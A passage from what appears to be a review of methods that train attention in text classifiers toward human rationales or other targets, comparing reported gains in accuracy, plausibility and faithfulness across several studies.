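and the researchers retrain the model with a penalty for departing from them.

Unlike the progressive method, this method gives every word its own target. But the softmax inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no word's target can be more than about 2.7 times another's. In a 16-word sentence, a target can be at most 0.15. The penalty therefore pushes attention towards a fairly flat distribution, and some of the benefit could come from that flatness. Retraining with the same targets shuffled among the words would test this.

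With MemNet, accuracy rose from 79.89% to 83.98% on restaurants, from 72.68% to 75.75% on laptops and from 68.34% to 72.10% on Twitter. These gains are larger than the progressive method's. But Feng and colleagues compare against that method's published figures, which their own MemNet already exceeded on restaurants and laptops before they changed its attention. With BERT, the gains were below one point. Their best BERT model scored lower on restaurants than their improved MemNet, which suggests that the BERT models were poorly tuned.

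Feng and colleagues also tried gradient scores as attention targets, and MemNet's accuracy fell on all three datasets. This seems to conflict with the results of Su and colleagues, who used gradients only to choose a few words and then took the correct label into account. Feng and colleagues conclude that a method can improve interpretability without improving performance. The reverse is also possible. Their evidence for better attention is limited to heat maps for a few film-review sentences. In one, the trained model attends to "drowsy", a rare word that the original model had missed.

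### More recent methods

Visual evidence is still common in aspect-based work. *S²GSL* (2024) trains attention to stay within the part of the sentence that belongs to the aspect. In the printed example, "food" gives too much weight to "great", which describes the waitstaff, until this training leads each aspect to give more weight to its own opinion word.

*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2025) makes word deletion part of training. The method, AttCal, treats attention weights as probabilities for choosing which words to delete. A small extra network learns a representation of the text from the labels, and AttCal rewards the model when the deletion changes that representation. Within the language model, only the attention parameters are updated.

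This seems close to training for comprehensiveness, but the reward also penalizes the deletion when it makes the correct label less likely. Deleting "dreadful" from a negative review should have that effect. If the penalty is strong, the training could discourage attention to the words that most support the correct label.

AttCal raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.25 to 2.4 points on three datasets. Liu also compared the three words that received the most attention in each of 100 SST sentences with three words chosen by annotators. The average overlap, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words in the two sets, was 0.68. Sharing two of the three words would give 0.5, so 0.68 is good evidence of plausibility.

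### Accuracy, appearance and faithfulness

The table shows what the main experiments in each study measured. An empty cell means that they did not measure that outcome.

| Study | Accuracy or F1 | Appearance of the attention | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | up 1.2 to 1.9 points | better in two examples | |
| Su and colleagues | up 0.8 to 2.1 points | better in one of two examples | |
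| Feng and colleagues | up 0.1 to 4.1 points on aspect data | better in a few examples | |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | about the same | | mixed for attention, better with gradients |
| Liu | up 0.25 to 2.4 points with RoBERTa | overlap of 0.68 with human choices | |

None of the methods in the table that were tried on aspect data has a faithfulness result. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness on their related task. On MPQA, the trained attention was accurate and plausible but did poorly at identifying the most influential word.

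Making attention look more plausible can also lower accuracy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* tested several kinds of attention training on LSTM models. Training on human rationales brought attention closer to the annotators' choices, but it lowered the F1 score on a dataset of sentence pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences share.

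*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) explains how trained highlights can look right without being faithful. Training may change only the type of explanation it directly rewards, while the model still relies on other words. The study compared the trained explanations with types that the training had not targeted, and concluded that earlier work had overstated how much such training makes models rely on plausible words.

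Attention is especially vulnerable to this problem when the hidden states are similar, because training could then shift attention to "dreadful" without making the model depend more on that word.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) raised agreement with human rationales from 0.019 to as much as 0.572 by strengthening the attention training. With a comprehensiveness of 0.417, the trained attention was competitive with other attention-based explanations but less faithful than LIME applied to a BERT model.

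The clearest recent comparison of accuracy with faithfulness trains gradient scores instead of attention. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes importance scores from several methods, including LIME applied to a large language model, and trains RoBERTa so that its own Integrated Gradients scores match them. The task is to identify what a customer wants, such as setting or checking an alarm. On a set of banking requests, the full method raised accuracy from 92.63% to 93.51% and comprehensiveness from 56.7% to 68.2%, while sufficiency improved from 35.9% to 24.0%. (These scores are percentages of the model's original confidence.)

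With only five training examples per category, though, the most accurate model gave less faithful explanations than the full method. Training on Integrated Gradients scores alone gave 79.09% accuracy and 68.1% on comprehensiveness, the deletion test, while the full method gave 78.63% and 74.0%.
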